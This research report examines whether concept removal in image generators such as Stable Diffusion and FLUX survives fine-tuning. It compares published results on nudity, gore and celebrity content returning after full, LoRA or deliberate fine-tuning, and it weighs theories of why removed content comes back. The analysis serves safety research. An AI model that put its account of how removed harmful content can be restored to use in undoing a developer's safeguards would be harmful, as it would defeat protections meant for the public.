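The table ranks the methods by robustness score, and a rank of 1 means the smallest increase in harm. The first three columns show the three profiles on everyday photographs. The next two show full fine-tuning on other data, ranked by average score. The last column also shows full fine-tuning on everyday photographs, but with harm measured using Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts.

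| Method | Full | Cross-attention | LoRA | Other languages | Art and medicine | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| UCE | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| SalUn | 3= | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| EraseDiff | 3= | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| ESD | 5= | 7 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| SPM | 5= | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| MACE | 7 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Scissorhands | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
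| STEREO | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

RECE ranks in the top three throughout. UCE ranks second after full fine-tuning on everyday photographs but only seventh after LoRA. Small differences in rank are not very reliable, because the supplement lists a single random seed for the fine-tuning runs and the detectors make errors.

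AdvUnlearn is trained against adversarial prompts, but it ranks last or second to last in every column. STEREO, which also trains against attacks, ranks ninth after full fine-tuning on everyday photographs. A removal that resists adversarial prompts can evidently be easy to undo by accident. Resistance to prompts doesn't rule out resistance to fine-tuning, since RECE, which also searches for inputs that restore the content, ranks first. The two have to be tested separately. The ranking may also depend on what was removed and on the kind of fine-tuning, because *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) found that AdvUnlearn held up better than UCE and ESD when the researchers deliberately retrained Van Gogh's style.

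A high rank means that harm increased little, not that the model ended up safest. Before fine-tuning, 6.2% of RECE's images and 7.4% of UCE's were harmful, compared with 0.2% for SalUn and 0.4% for MACE. If the reconstructed formula is right, full fine-tuning on everyday photographs raised these shares to about 6.4% for RECE, 8.0% for UCE, 3.4% for SalUn and 4.6% for MACE. A developer who chose the most durable method would then have released a more harmful model than one who chose SalUn.

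The type of data mattered too. Nine of the eleven methods had a lower average score with foreign-language captions than with English ones. The foreign-language captions were translations for the same kind of everyday photographs, so the language is a more likely cause than the images. Every method did better with art and medical images than with foreign-language captions, although RECE, UCE, ESD and SPM did best on ordinary photographs with English captions.

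In a separate LoRA test with AdvUnlearn, ESD, SPM and UCE, raising the rank from 4 to 8 and then 16 increased the harm every time. This supports Alam and colleagues' view that LoRA does less damage when it has less capacity to change the model. It doesn't explain why UCE, SPM, AdvUnlearn and Forget-Me-Not all scored lower with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, even though the LoRA runs were much shorter.

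The problem also occurs in newer models. Alam and colleagues tested fewer methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and two transformer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. After general fine-tuning, UCE lost less of the removal than ESD on all four. They also tested AdvUnlearn on SDXL, where it again did worst.

### When people judge the images

He et al. asked people, instead of detectors, to judge the images. They used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned the model on 1,220 anime-style pictures and generated images from 50 unsafe I2P prompts. Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, they tried DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. As a control, they fine-tuned the original model in the same ways.

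| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| UCE | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| UCE, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| UCE, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| UCE, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning only | 29 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| LoRA only | 26 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| DoRA only | 34 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

UCE reduced the number of unsafe images from 10 to 2, and fine-tuning raised it to 8, 11 or 5. This apparent reversal is harder to interpret because Stable Diffusion's built-in filter had replaced some images with black squares, so nobody could judge them. After full fine-tuning and DoRA, no images were blocked. He et al. interpret this drop as a further loss of safety, because the filter no longer blocked images that it should have.

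If blocked images are also counted as unsafe, the UCE model produced 9 unsafe images before fine-tuning, 8 after full fine-tuning, 5 after DoRA and 15 after LoRA, while the fine-tuned controls produced between 16 and 18. By this count, only LoRA undid most of the removal. We can't tell which count is closer to the truth without knowing what was behind the black squares.

The FLUX result is easier to interpret because the filter blocked no images. UCE reduced the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning then raised it to 7. Fine-tuning therefore reversed about half of the reduction, although with 50 images this is only a rough estimate. A model fine-tuned without UCE produced 9 unsafe images.

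He and colleagues also tracked the images produced by a single prompt for an unclothed man during DoRA fine-tuning of the edited Stable Diffusion model. By step 800 the man appeared topless, around the time the anime style became obvious. An anime style doesn't require bare skin, so the style alone doesn't explain the change.

The paper's figures for DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, concern another use of UCE, balancing the genders of people in six professions. The average change in the measure of gender balance was 0.057 after DreamBooth and 0.115 after each of the other three methods. DreamBooth's smaller change is unsurprising, because He and colleagues' version learned a new token and froze the rest of the model. The average also counts changes in either direction as a loss. The largest change in the table, for teachers after LoRA, was from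 0.53 to 0.24. Zero means perfect balance, so this was an improvement by the paper's own definition.

According to the paper's summary, DoRA reverses edits most strongly, yet LoRA led to more than twice as many unsafe images as DoRA. The training is also described inconsistently, with one passage saying that LoRA and DoRA changed only the text encoder and another that they left it frozen. UCE edits the U-Net, so if the first passage is correct, the unsafe content returned even though fine-tuning didn't change the matrices UCE had edited.

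### Where the studies agree and conflict

Fine-tuning undid more of ESD's removal than of UCE's in tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues and in tests by Alam and colleagues. For unsafe content, the comparison by Alam and colleagues is fairer because its ESD and UCE models started from similar levels of harm.

The studies disagree about whether UCE's removals survive LoRA training. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw no celebrities return after LoRA training, but UCE ranked seventh under LoRA in SPQR, and LoRA left the most unsafe images in the human ratings by He and colleagues. The type of content may explain the difference. UCE edits how the model responds to words, so a celebrity's name is a narrow target, while prompts can produce violence or nudity in countless ways, many of which UCE never edited.

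Results conflict more sharply for EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a LoRA restored removed content almost completely in many of their tests, yet all three methods rank in the top five under LoRA in SPQR. The two studies may not have tested comparable removals. Before fine-tuning, SalUn's rate of unsafe images was 84% in one study and 0.2% in the other, and different prompts and detectors could explain only part of that gap. The fine-tuning images also differed. One study used generated images from the same domain, and the other used everyday photographs. Related images should restore more of the removed content, but no experiment has varied only the fine-tuning images.

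Even the basic quality of an edited model can vary between teams. He et al. left UCE on SDXL out of their comparison because it often produced grey or noisy images, but Alam et al. report a quality score of 0.931 for the same combination, close to the best in their table.

### Noticing and repairing the loss

Someone who fine-tunes a model in good faith may see no sign that the removal has weakened. In tests by Alam and colleagues, image quality improved for all eleven methods after fine-tuning, and no model became worse at following harmless prompts. EraseDiff improved the most, with its FID falling by about 217 points, because the removal had badly damaged its images. Some of the apparent safety before fine-tuning may have come from that damage.

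Repeating the removal after fine-tuning helps. Alam and colleagues reapplied three methods to their fine-tuned models and recovered 86% of the original safety level with RECE, 81% with ESD and 60% with Forget-Me-Not. A company that fine-tunes its own models can make this a routine step. A developer who has published the weights has to rely on the people who fine-tune them to know that something was removed, check whether it has returned and run the removal again.

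## Does it survive fine-tuning by someone who wants the content back?

In the few tests that researchers have published, the removal mostly does not survive this kind of fine-tuning. How easily the content returns depends partly on what the person doing the fine-tuning has available.

Some people who want the content back will have examples of it to fine-tune on. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) found that fine-tuning on such examples could largely reverse removals by ESD and UCE within minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The tests used harmless objects and painting styles, so the result may not carry over to nudity or gore. Papers that propose defences also run this kind of test.

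Other people who want the content back will have only related images, such as pictures of golf clubs and fairways but none of golf balls. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested this case across ten kinds of content, including nudity. The celebrity tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues also fit this case, although the researchers didn't choose their images to bring back removed content. Language models have a similar weakness. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, got harmful output back from one by training it on public medical articles.

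Someone else might not train at all, and instead load a LoRA add-on that another person trained on the original model. If the removal turned a weight matrix $W_0$ into $W_0 + R$, the user then runs

$$W = W_0 + R + BA$$

The add-on $BA$ was fitted to $W_0$, so its effect on the edited model is hard to predict. If the removal only stopped a word from evoking the content, an add-on that links the word to the picture itself might restore it. If the removal changed layers that the add-on relies on, the pictures might just be bad. Neither George and colleagues nor Liu and Zhang tested this. Applying the add-on takes no data or training steps from the user, so a removal could have good durability figures for every amount of fine-tuning and still fail here.

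A user who can get the original weights doesn't need fine-tuning to recover the removed content. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) lists both fine-tuning and using weights from before the removal as ways to attack the weights directly.

### What George and colleagues did

George and colleagues removed content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the edited models on images of related subjects. When the removed content was golf balls, these subjects ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 3, so training on them shouldn't simply pull the edited model back towards the original, and used a classifier to discard any that showed the removed content.

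Choosing related subjects for fine-tuning requires knowing what the developer removed. The set-up is therefore more like a deliberate attempt to restore the content than a hobbyist's accident, even though George and colleagues present the result as a flaw in the removals. They also report that content returns after training on general or unrelated subjects, but the main figures can't show this because the most closely related subjects always came first.

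The study covers nine methods but doesn't test all nine on any one kind of content. This report has already mentioned six of them: ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, EraseDiff and SPM. Receler inserts small adapters and trains them against adversarial prompts. Concept Ablation trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as a broader one. The last method appears in the tables as SA, presumably short for Selective Amnesia.

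George and colleagues measured resurgence with the CLIP score and with a classifier that gives the share of images showing the removed content. They combined the two in a "revival point", the number of related subjects the model has to train on before the classifier finds the content in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's.

The table gives the results for nudity on 20 prompts from I2P. The original model produced nudity in 95% of images and had a CLIP score of 0.32 (not multiplied by the usual 100).

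| Method | Nudity before fine-tuning | Nudity after fine-tuning | CLIP score after | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0% | 61% | 0.28 | none |
| MACE | 16% | 70% | 0.23 | none |
| ESD | 24% | 73% | 0.31 | 2 |
| SA | 64% | 94% | 0.31 | 3 |
| SPM | 72% | 73% | 0.32 | 0 |

The revival point is misleading for Receler and MACE. By that measure their removals held, yet most of their images contained nudity after fine-tuning. The removals counted as successful only because the images had low CLIP scores, meaning they matched their prompts poorly. A low score is a reasonable sign that a golf ball hasn't come back properly, but for nudity, a developer would presumably care more about whether it appears at all than whether the rest of the picture is right.

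SPM's revival point of 0 means the content counted as present before any fine-tuning. The removal had hardly worked, so there was little to restore.

The nudity figures don't include UCE. *The Illusion of Unlearning* has sample images in which nudity returns after UCE, but samples don't show how often that happens.

### Some removals held

UCE has figures for objects and celebrities, where it held up much better than ESD. The next table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier found the removed content, before and after fine-tuning.

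| Removed content | Original model | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 15 | 1 → 11 |
| Dog | 100 | 18 → 100 | 28 → 49 | 0 → 5 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 0 → 39 | 3 → 24 | 0 → 2 |
| Brad Pitt | 68 | 3 → 54 | 4 → 33 | 4 → 24 |
| Angelina Jolie | 92 | 8 → 52 | 28 → 32 | 34 → 36 |
| Lionel Messi | 71 | 8 → 55 | 28 → 38 | 24 → 36 |

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* overstates the study's findings when it says that fine-tuning consistently revives removed content with every method examined. The rate for Pikachu was only 2%, and Receler's rate for golf balls rose only from 0% to 4%. But no method prevented revival for every kind of content. With Receler, nudity rose from 0% to 61%, and with UCE, which did well on objects, Van Gogh's style rose from 31% to 53%.

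The numbers are rough. The golf ball and Van Gogh rates each come from 100 images, so sampling error alone could shift a rate near 50% by about ten points. All the numbers also come from one old model. He et al. found that fine-tuning partly reversed UCE on the newer FLUX, but they fine-tuned on harmless anime pictures rather than material related to the removed content.

### Restoring compared with teaching

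A removal should be judged by how much faster the model relearns the concept than a model that had never seen it would learn it. If both need 100 training steps, the removal did everything one could reasonably ask. If the first needs 100 and the second would need 10,000, the removal left most of the knowledge in place.

So the cost of restoring removed content should be set against the cost of teaching it to a model that never had it. Even a perfect removal only gets a developer to that second model, so removal can't be expected to raise the cost any higher. (Immunisation tries to go further by making the model bad at learning the content in the first place.)

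Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, turn this into a test. Let $M_U$ be the model after removal and $M_{RS}$ a model trained from scratch without the removed examples. Fine-tune both in the same way, written $A$, on the same data $D$. The removal passes if

$$\text{Acc}_F\big(A(M_U, D)\big) \le \text{Acc}_F\big(A(M_{RS}, D)\big)$$

where $\text{Acc}_F$ is the accuracy on removed examples that are not in $D$.

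The test used image classifiers, small networks that label pictures instead of making them. One experiment removed the influence of 500 unusual aeroplane pictures from a trained classifier, and its accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%. For several removal methods, fine-tuning on only the remaining data brought accuracy back to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the pictures stayed at around 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the recovered accuracy must have come from something the removal methods had left behind.

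The test needed unusual pictures. A classifier will correctly label an ordinary aeroplane it has never seen, so with ordinary pictures both models score close to 100% and the test detects no difference between them.

No study appears to have made this comparison for image generators, but we can guess the outcome for some of the results above. Pictures of other actors can't teach a model what Brad Pitt looks like, so if a model had never seen him, its rate for him would stay near zero however long it trained on them, apart from classifier errors. ESD's rate for him rose from 3% to 54%, so the face was almost certainly still in the model, unless some pictures of him slipped through the screening.

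The case of golf balls is less clear, because a model that knows tennis balls and has just trained on pictures of driving ranges might put together something that passes for a golf ball. A model can also produce nudity by combining what it knows about bodies and skin. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced some nudity after its developers had filtered the training data. Some of the rise from 0% to 61% with Receler could therefore be new learning, and only a comparison with a model that was never taught the content would show how much.

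A model that had never learned the content would also learn it quickly from a trainer's examples, so a fast return is, by itself, weak evidence that a model kept what was removed. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a model without prior knowledge of the content in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, which examines whether filtering training data can stop misuse. To simulate a perfect filter, they used a harmless stand-in, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model couldn't draw the character from its name or from 20 descriptions, each tried five times. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it could, and it could also draw the character wearing glasses, which required combining the character with separate knowledge. Creţu and colleagues estimate that this sort of adaptation takes under an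 hour on a cheaply rented GPU.

A researcher could easily supply the missing half of the comparison by teaching a model the character, removing it, and measuring how much training brings it back compared with how much it took the first time. This would only be an approximation, because a recently added concept may be stored differently in the weights from one learned over months of original training, but it would be far cheaper than training two large models from scratch.

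Restoring removed content probably takes less training than teaching it from scratch. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post about language models, argues that most removals barely change the weights, so later training only has to reconnect the parts of the model that produced the content.

### Does raising the cost help?

A removal can probably be useful without being permanent, because many people who would prompt a downloaded model won't collect images and train it. Those who try may do it badly. After fine-tuning, the MACE model produced nudity in 70% of images but followed prompts poorly, with a CLIP score of 0.23 against the original 0.32. An unskilled user might give up after results like these.

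Only one person has to succeed in restoring the content, because a restored model is a file that anyone can copy. Restoring a model also takes less skill than it used to. Creţu and colleagues note that adapting a model once took technical knowledge, but that tutorials and one-click services have since appeared.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people want the content and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of restoring the model and sharing it. At least one of them will almost certainly succeed. If a better removal method makes each person ten times less likely to do so, the chance of a shared copy is still 63%. A hundredfold reduction lowers it to about 10%. For content that very few people want, even making restoration somewhat harder could be enough. It could also help if each user wants something different, so that no shared copy would meet their needs.

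Partial restoration is also often good enough for the person doing it. Creţu and colleagues split the cost of misuse into the time $t_1$ to adapt the model and the time $t_2$ to make and check one image, multiplied by the number of images $Q$ needed for a likely success:

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q$$

If each image shows the content with probability $r$, then $Q$ is the smallest $n$ for which $1-(1-r)^n$ reaches the chosen chance of success, say 95%. Before fine-tuning, a golf ball appeared in 1% of the UCE model's images, which gives $Q = 299$. Afterwards the rate was 11%, which gives $Q = 26$. At five seconds per image, that reduces the time needed from 25 minutes to about two. UCE's 11% is well below ESD's 54%, but a patient user needs only 22 more images with UCE than with ESD.

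For open weights, Creţu and colleagues say that a defence should aim to make successful adaptation take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Removal alone almost certainly can't meet that standard. Their own model, which had never been trained on a particular cartoon character, learned it from 200 pictures in less than an hour. Nudity and gore are more varied and might take longer to teach, but probably not by enough to deter the most determined of 10,000 people. For content in such demand, a good removal mainly delays access until somebody shares a restored copy.

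## Why does removed content come back?

Researchers have offered three explanations. The removal may only have suppressed the content, so the model can still draw it once later training undoes the suppression. The removal may have changed the weights so little that further training easily reverses the change. Or the model may have lost the category but still be able to rebuild it from concepts it was supposed to keep, such as bodies and skin.

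More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, since a small change to the weights is also likely to leave knowledge in place. But they call for different responses. A more thorough removal might last if the content was only suppressed, but even a complete removal may fail if the model can still assemble the content from harmless parts.

### Suppressed or deleted?

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes two aims that people often confuse: removing the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, and stopping the model from producing particular outputs. ESD, UCE and DUO all serve the second aim, suppression, because none of them is designed to undo the influence of identified training images.

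Lu and colleagues, who tested seven removal methods with objects and art styles, make a similar distinction between two kinds of removal. In what they call guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it but can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model is unlikely to generate the concept whatever the input. An ordinary prompt isn't enough to distinguish them, because a diffusion model generates a coherent picture even for a random string of letters. If a prompt for a dog produces a coherent picture without one, the model may still be able to generate dogs.

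In tests, ESD and UCE behaved like avoidance. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, came closest to destruction. When a model trained this way had to finish images that the original model had begun, the concept appeared in 3.2% of them, compared with 62.1% for UCE. But gradient ascent severely damaged unrelated concepts, about as much as STEREO did, and extra randomness during generation still sometimes brought the removed concept back.

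Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, looked for removed content in the starting noise instead of the prompt. For each picture of a removed concept, they worked backwards to find noise from which the edited model would reproduce it. They tested nine removal methods and six concepts, including nudity, churches and Van Gogh's style, but not every combination. The edited models reproduced the pictures closely.

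Rusanovsky and colleagues also measured whether this noise looked like the random noise a model normally starts from. On their scale, 1 means the noise is as plausible as the noise for everyday photographs, and a good removal should score much higher. The highest score was 2.49, for parachutes removed with ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the unmodified one. They conclude that the models hadn't really forgotten the concepts.

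The result shows that an edited model can still generate these pictures, but not that it is likely to. The starting noise is 16,384 random numbers, so the chance of sampling anything close to one particular pattern is negligible, even if that pattern looks like ordinary noise.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also raise a deeper problem, which is that a model can reproduce a picture without any specific knowledge of its subject. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and repeated the procedure. The edited model roughly reproduced the scrambled picture too, although it is very unlikely to have memorized it.

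The scrambled church's noise was less plausible, with a negative log-likelihood of 23,890 compared with 23,050 for the intact church. For 16,384 independent normal numbers, the average is about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90. The intact church is therefore about two standard deviations from the average and the scrambled one about seven, so the method can at least distinguish a natural picture from an unnatural one. But a model trained without pictures of churches might also treat a church as natural, because it was trained on pictures of walls, windows and sky. The study's baseline was the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had learned all six concepts, so the results can't separate suppressed knowledge from general ability.

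*UNO* (2025) comp
ares simpler image generators that had forgotten a class with a model retrained without that class, after giving each 50 training updates with 20 examples of it. All the models that had forgotten the class produced it less often than the retrained model did on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but more often on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Something had evidently survived the removal from the face models, whereas the digit models had become worse at learning the class than a model that was new to it. Each figure comes from a single run and 128 generated samples, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

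### What the edited weights reveal

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (October 2026) shows that a person with both the original and the edited weights can work out which concepts the developer removed, and how many. The method compares the change in the weights with the way the model represents ordinary words. It requires no generated images and no knowledge of how the developer removed the concepts.

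The tests covered Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and two video models. In every setting, the method identified the exact set of removed objects for at least 90% of the edited models, and usually for all of them. Some of these models had 20 objects removed at once. A developer therefore can't rely on the list of removed concepts staying private if the original weights are public.

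The two-dimensional UCE example shows why this is possible. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

$$W - W^{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix changes the output for the unwanted word, $(1,0)$, but not for the preserved word, $(0,1)$, so the difference reveals what the developer removed.

Such a trace would be expected if the removal were a narrow correction to an otherwise intact network. It doesn't prove that the knowledge survived, because an edit that destroyed everything a model knew about churches would also leave a trace pointing to churches. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* doesn't test whether the models relearn the concepts, but it gives some indication of how far removals move the weights. The smallest change it found in an edited matrix was about one part in 10,000 of the matrix's overall size, although other matrices changed more.

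### Do the weights stay too close to the original?

The best evidence that closeness matters comes from image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to know why fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone had brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to nearly 100%. They measured the straight-line distance between the original weights $\theta_P$ and the weights after removal $\theta_U$:

$$\lVert \theta_U - \theta_P \rVert_2$$

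Fine-tuning easily reversed the removal when the method had changed the model's weights only a little. Methods that held up better had changed the weights more, often because they included a penalty that shrinks the weights throughout training.

Siddiqui and colleagues also blended the two networks in different proportions and tested each blend:

$$\theta(m) = (1-m)\,\theta_P + m\,\theta_U, \qquad 0 \le m \le 1$$

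Blending the original network with one trained from scratch without the removed pictures caused accuracy to collapse partway between them, so the two are separate solutions with bad ones in between. Accuracy did not collapse when the original was blended with edited networks whose removals were easily reversed. Those networks can therefore be moved back to the original without passing through one that works badly. The distance between the original and edited networks predicted whether a removal lasted better than the drop in accuracy did.

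The proposed remedy is to push the weights away from their original values. One version adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained data. Another rewards distance from the original weights while keeping the network accurate on the retained data. Both made the removal much more resistant to later fine-tuning than existing methods did. TAR, a defence designed to protect language models against such fine-tuning, added no resistance in the same setting. The added resistance came with lower accuracy on new pictures, and the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy.

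The remedy was tested on small classifiers and may not transfer well to image generators. Both versions disturb the network without specifying what to forget, then retrain it on the retained data, so it loses whatever it can't relearn from those data. In the classifier experiment, the retained data are the other 49,500 training pictures. For Stable Diffusion, they would be an enormous web collection, and retraining on a small sample would probably damage the model's knowledge of everything the sample lacks.

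The jump to nearly 100% may also exaggerate the risk from an ordinary user, because someone who downloads an image model rarely has its original training data. When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures the network hadn't trained on, the forgotten pictures came back somewhat less strongly.

Rounding a model's weights also tests the distance explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models recovered removed knowledge when their weights were simply stored at lower precision. If removal moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, rounding to two decimals turns both values into 0.50 and erases the change. Siddiqui and colleagues' own classifiers didn't recover this way. They suggest that removal changes each weight less in very large models, so we can't assume that an image generator would behave like either the language models or the classifiers.

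Distance from the original weights can't be the whole explanation, because weights can move a long way without changing what the model does. In cross-attention, doubling the matrix that produces the queries and halving the one that produces the keys leaves $QK^{\top}$ unchanged. The weights are now far from the originals, but the model produces the same images. A reward for distance therefore has to be combined with something that ensures the distance affects the model's behavior.

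*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models, links the durability of a removal to how the material to forget aligns with the material to retain. It also reports that, for every removal method, fine-tuning on both recovered the most forgotten content. A model could look robust when the attacker had only retained material, yet return most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had some of the material to forget. Failing a test that uses only retained material is therefore strong evidence against a removal, but passing it is much weaker evidence in its favour.

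Neither explanation so far fits UCE well. It is about as pure a case of suppression as there is, yet fine-tuning usually reversed its removals less than ESD's. Suppression makes it possible for content to return, but whether it does also depends on whether later training happens to restore access to it.

### Does overlap with the fine-tuning data cause resurgence?

Suriyakumar and colleagues brought back removed celebrities by fine-tuning on other celebrities, and they propose a theory of when removed content returns. They replace the network with a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise in a noised image $x_t$ as $Wx_t$. They represent the removed concept as a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$ in the space of images, and the projection $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in those directions. They count a removal as successful when $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$.

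Their first result is a lower limit on how strongly fine-tuning pushes on the removed part of $W$. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the space that the fine-tuning gradients span, then

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W L\rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}})$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the overall size of a matrix, and $\gamma$, the smallest eigenvalue of the product, is meant to measure the overlap between the two spaces. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that overlap drives resurgence and that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable.

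The model is simple enough to calculate the gradient exactly. If the fine-tuning images have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$\nabla_W L = 2\big(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\big), \qquad \Sigma_t = \alpha_t\Sigma + (1-\alpha_t)I$$

When the removed part of $W$ is zero, the first term disappears from that part, which leaves

$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$$

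The published limit doesn't include the covariance of the fine-tuning images, so in that limit the push toward the removed content is the same whether the user trains on other actors, landscapes or blank pictures. The limit is true, but it doesn't show that removed content comes back because it overlaps with the fine-tuning images.

The limit can be zero even when the overlap is complete. For example, suppose there are two directions, the removed concept is the first, and the gradients span both. Then $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so $\gamma = 0$, although the actual gradient has size $2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$.

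The second result concerns how far the weights then move. Take a single removed direction in which the fine-tuning images have variance $v$. The weight $w$ in that direction starts at zero, and full training takes it to

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t v + 1 - \alpha_t}$$

At $\alpha_t = 0.9$ this is 0.32 for $v = 1$ and 2.9 for $v = 0.01$. The example illustrates the second point that Suriyakumar and colleagues make, which is that directions with little variance react most. (Their main text prints the corresponding limit with an extra factor of 2 that the proof in the appendix doesn't have. With that factor, the weight for $v = 1$ would have to move by at least 0.63, twice as far as it does.)

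However, a large weight doesn't mean that a lot of content has come back. A model with zero weight in some direction predicts no noise there, so the sampler leaves the noise in. Setting $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$ therefore describes a model that produces static in the removed directions, not one that leaves the concept out cleanly. By contrast, a model that has learned that a direction is empty predicts that everything there is noise. Its weight is $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, the highest the formula allows, which is 3.16 at $\alpha_t = 0.9$.

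The table is for one direction whose weight starts at zero. The third column gives the number of gradient steps, at a learning rate of 0.01, needed to move the weight halfway to its final value. The last column is for a model trained fully at every noise level.

| Variance $v$ of the fine-tuning images | Final weight at $\alpha_t = 0.9$ | Steps to get halfway | Standard deviation of what the model then generates |
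|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 34 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.90 | 318 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 3.16 | 346 | 0 |

The low-variance direction ends with the larger weight but takes about nine times as long to get halfway there, and the model then generates less in that direction. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a possibly related result in language models, which relearned less when the removal also acted on the minor components of their internal representations, the directions in which those representations vary least. This held when the models being compared had initially forgotten equally well. The slow recovery in the table would fit that result, but a one-direction calculation is far simpler than a language model.

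The overlap claim fares better if the removal starts from the weight that leaves the direction empty, $w = 1/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The gradient is then

$$\frac{2\alpha_t v}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

which is zero when the fine-tuning images don't vary in the removed direction and grows in proportion to how much they do. At $\alpha_t = 0.9$ it is 5.7 for $v = 1$ and 0.057 for $v = 0.01$. Overlap now matters in the way that Suriyakumar and colleagues say, but their second point is reversed, because the high-variance direction reacts most.

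In both versions, the model ends up generating only what the new images contain. The linear model is a single matrix, with no other layers that could retain a suppressed face, so it can't explain how fine-tuning on pictures of other people brought back the celebrities that ESD had removed. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the linear case and may not extend to real networks.

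Overlap has a clearer meaning in the text matrices that UCE edits. Suppose someone fine-tunes one of them by plain gradient descent with the text encoder frozen. Every update is a sum of terms $g_j c_j^{\top}$, where $c_j$ is a text vector from a training caption and $g_j$ is the error signal for it. With learning rate $\eta$, the output for the removed word $c$ changes by

$$\Delta W c = -\eta \sum_j g_j\,(c_j^{\top}c)$$

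Fine-tuning on a caption changes the removed word's output only to the extent that the caption's text vectors resemble that word's, and not at all if they are all at right angles to it. This could be one reason UCE's celebrity removals lasted, since captions about other people may barely affect a particular name, whereas many harmless captions contain words with vectors close to that of "nudity". The relationship between similarity and change holds only roughly in practice, because the optimisers people use rescale the updates.

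Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a compatible conjecture, that later fine-tuning may reverse MACE's removals more easily than UCE's because MACE itself relies partly on fine-tuning. UCE instead maps the removed name directly to a broader concept such as "a person".

### Can the model rebuild the category from parts?

An image model can generate content that isn't directly present in its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* calls such content latent information and points out that output suppression mostly targets it. Deleting the influence of every nude photograph would therefore not guarantee that a model can't produce nudity. The nudity that Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced may be an example.

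Rebuilding might explain why some of the golf balls returned, but not why an actor's face did when the fine-tuning pictures don't show that actor. Nudity and gore, the cases that matter most here, both seem easy to rebuild. Gore combines injuries, red liquid and bodies, each of which also appears in harmless pictures. Both categories probably come back partly as old knowledge and partly as new combinations, and the published resurgence rates count both kinds of return together.

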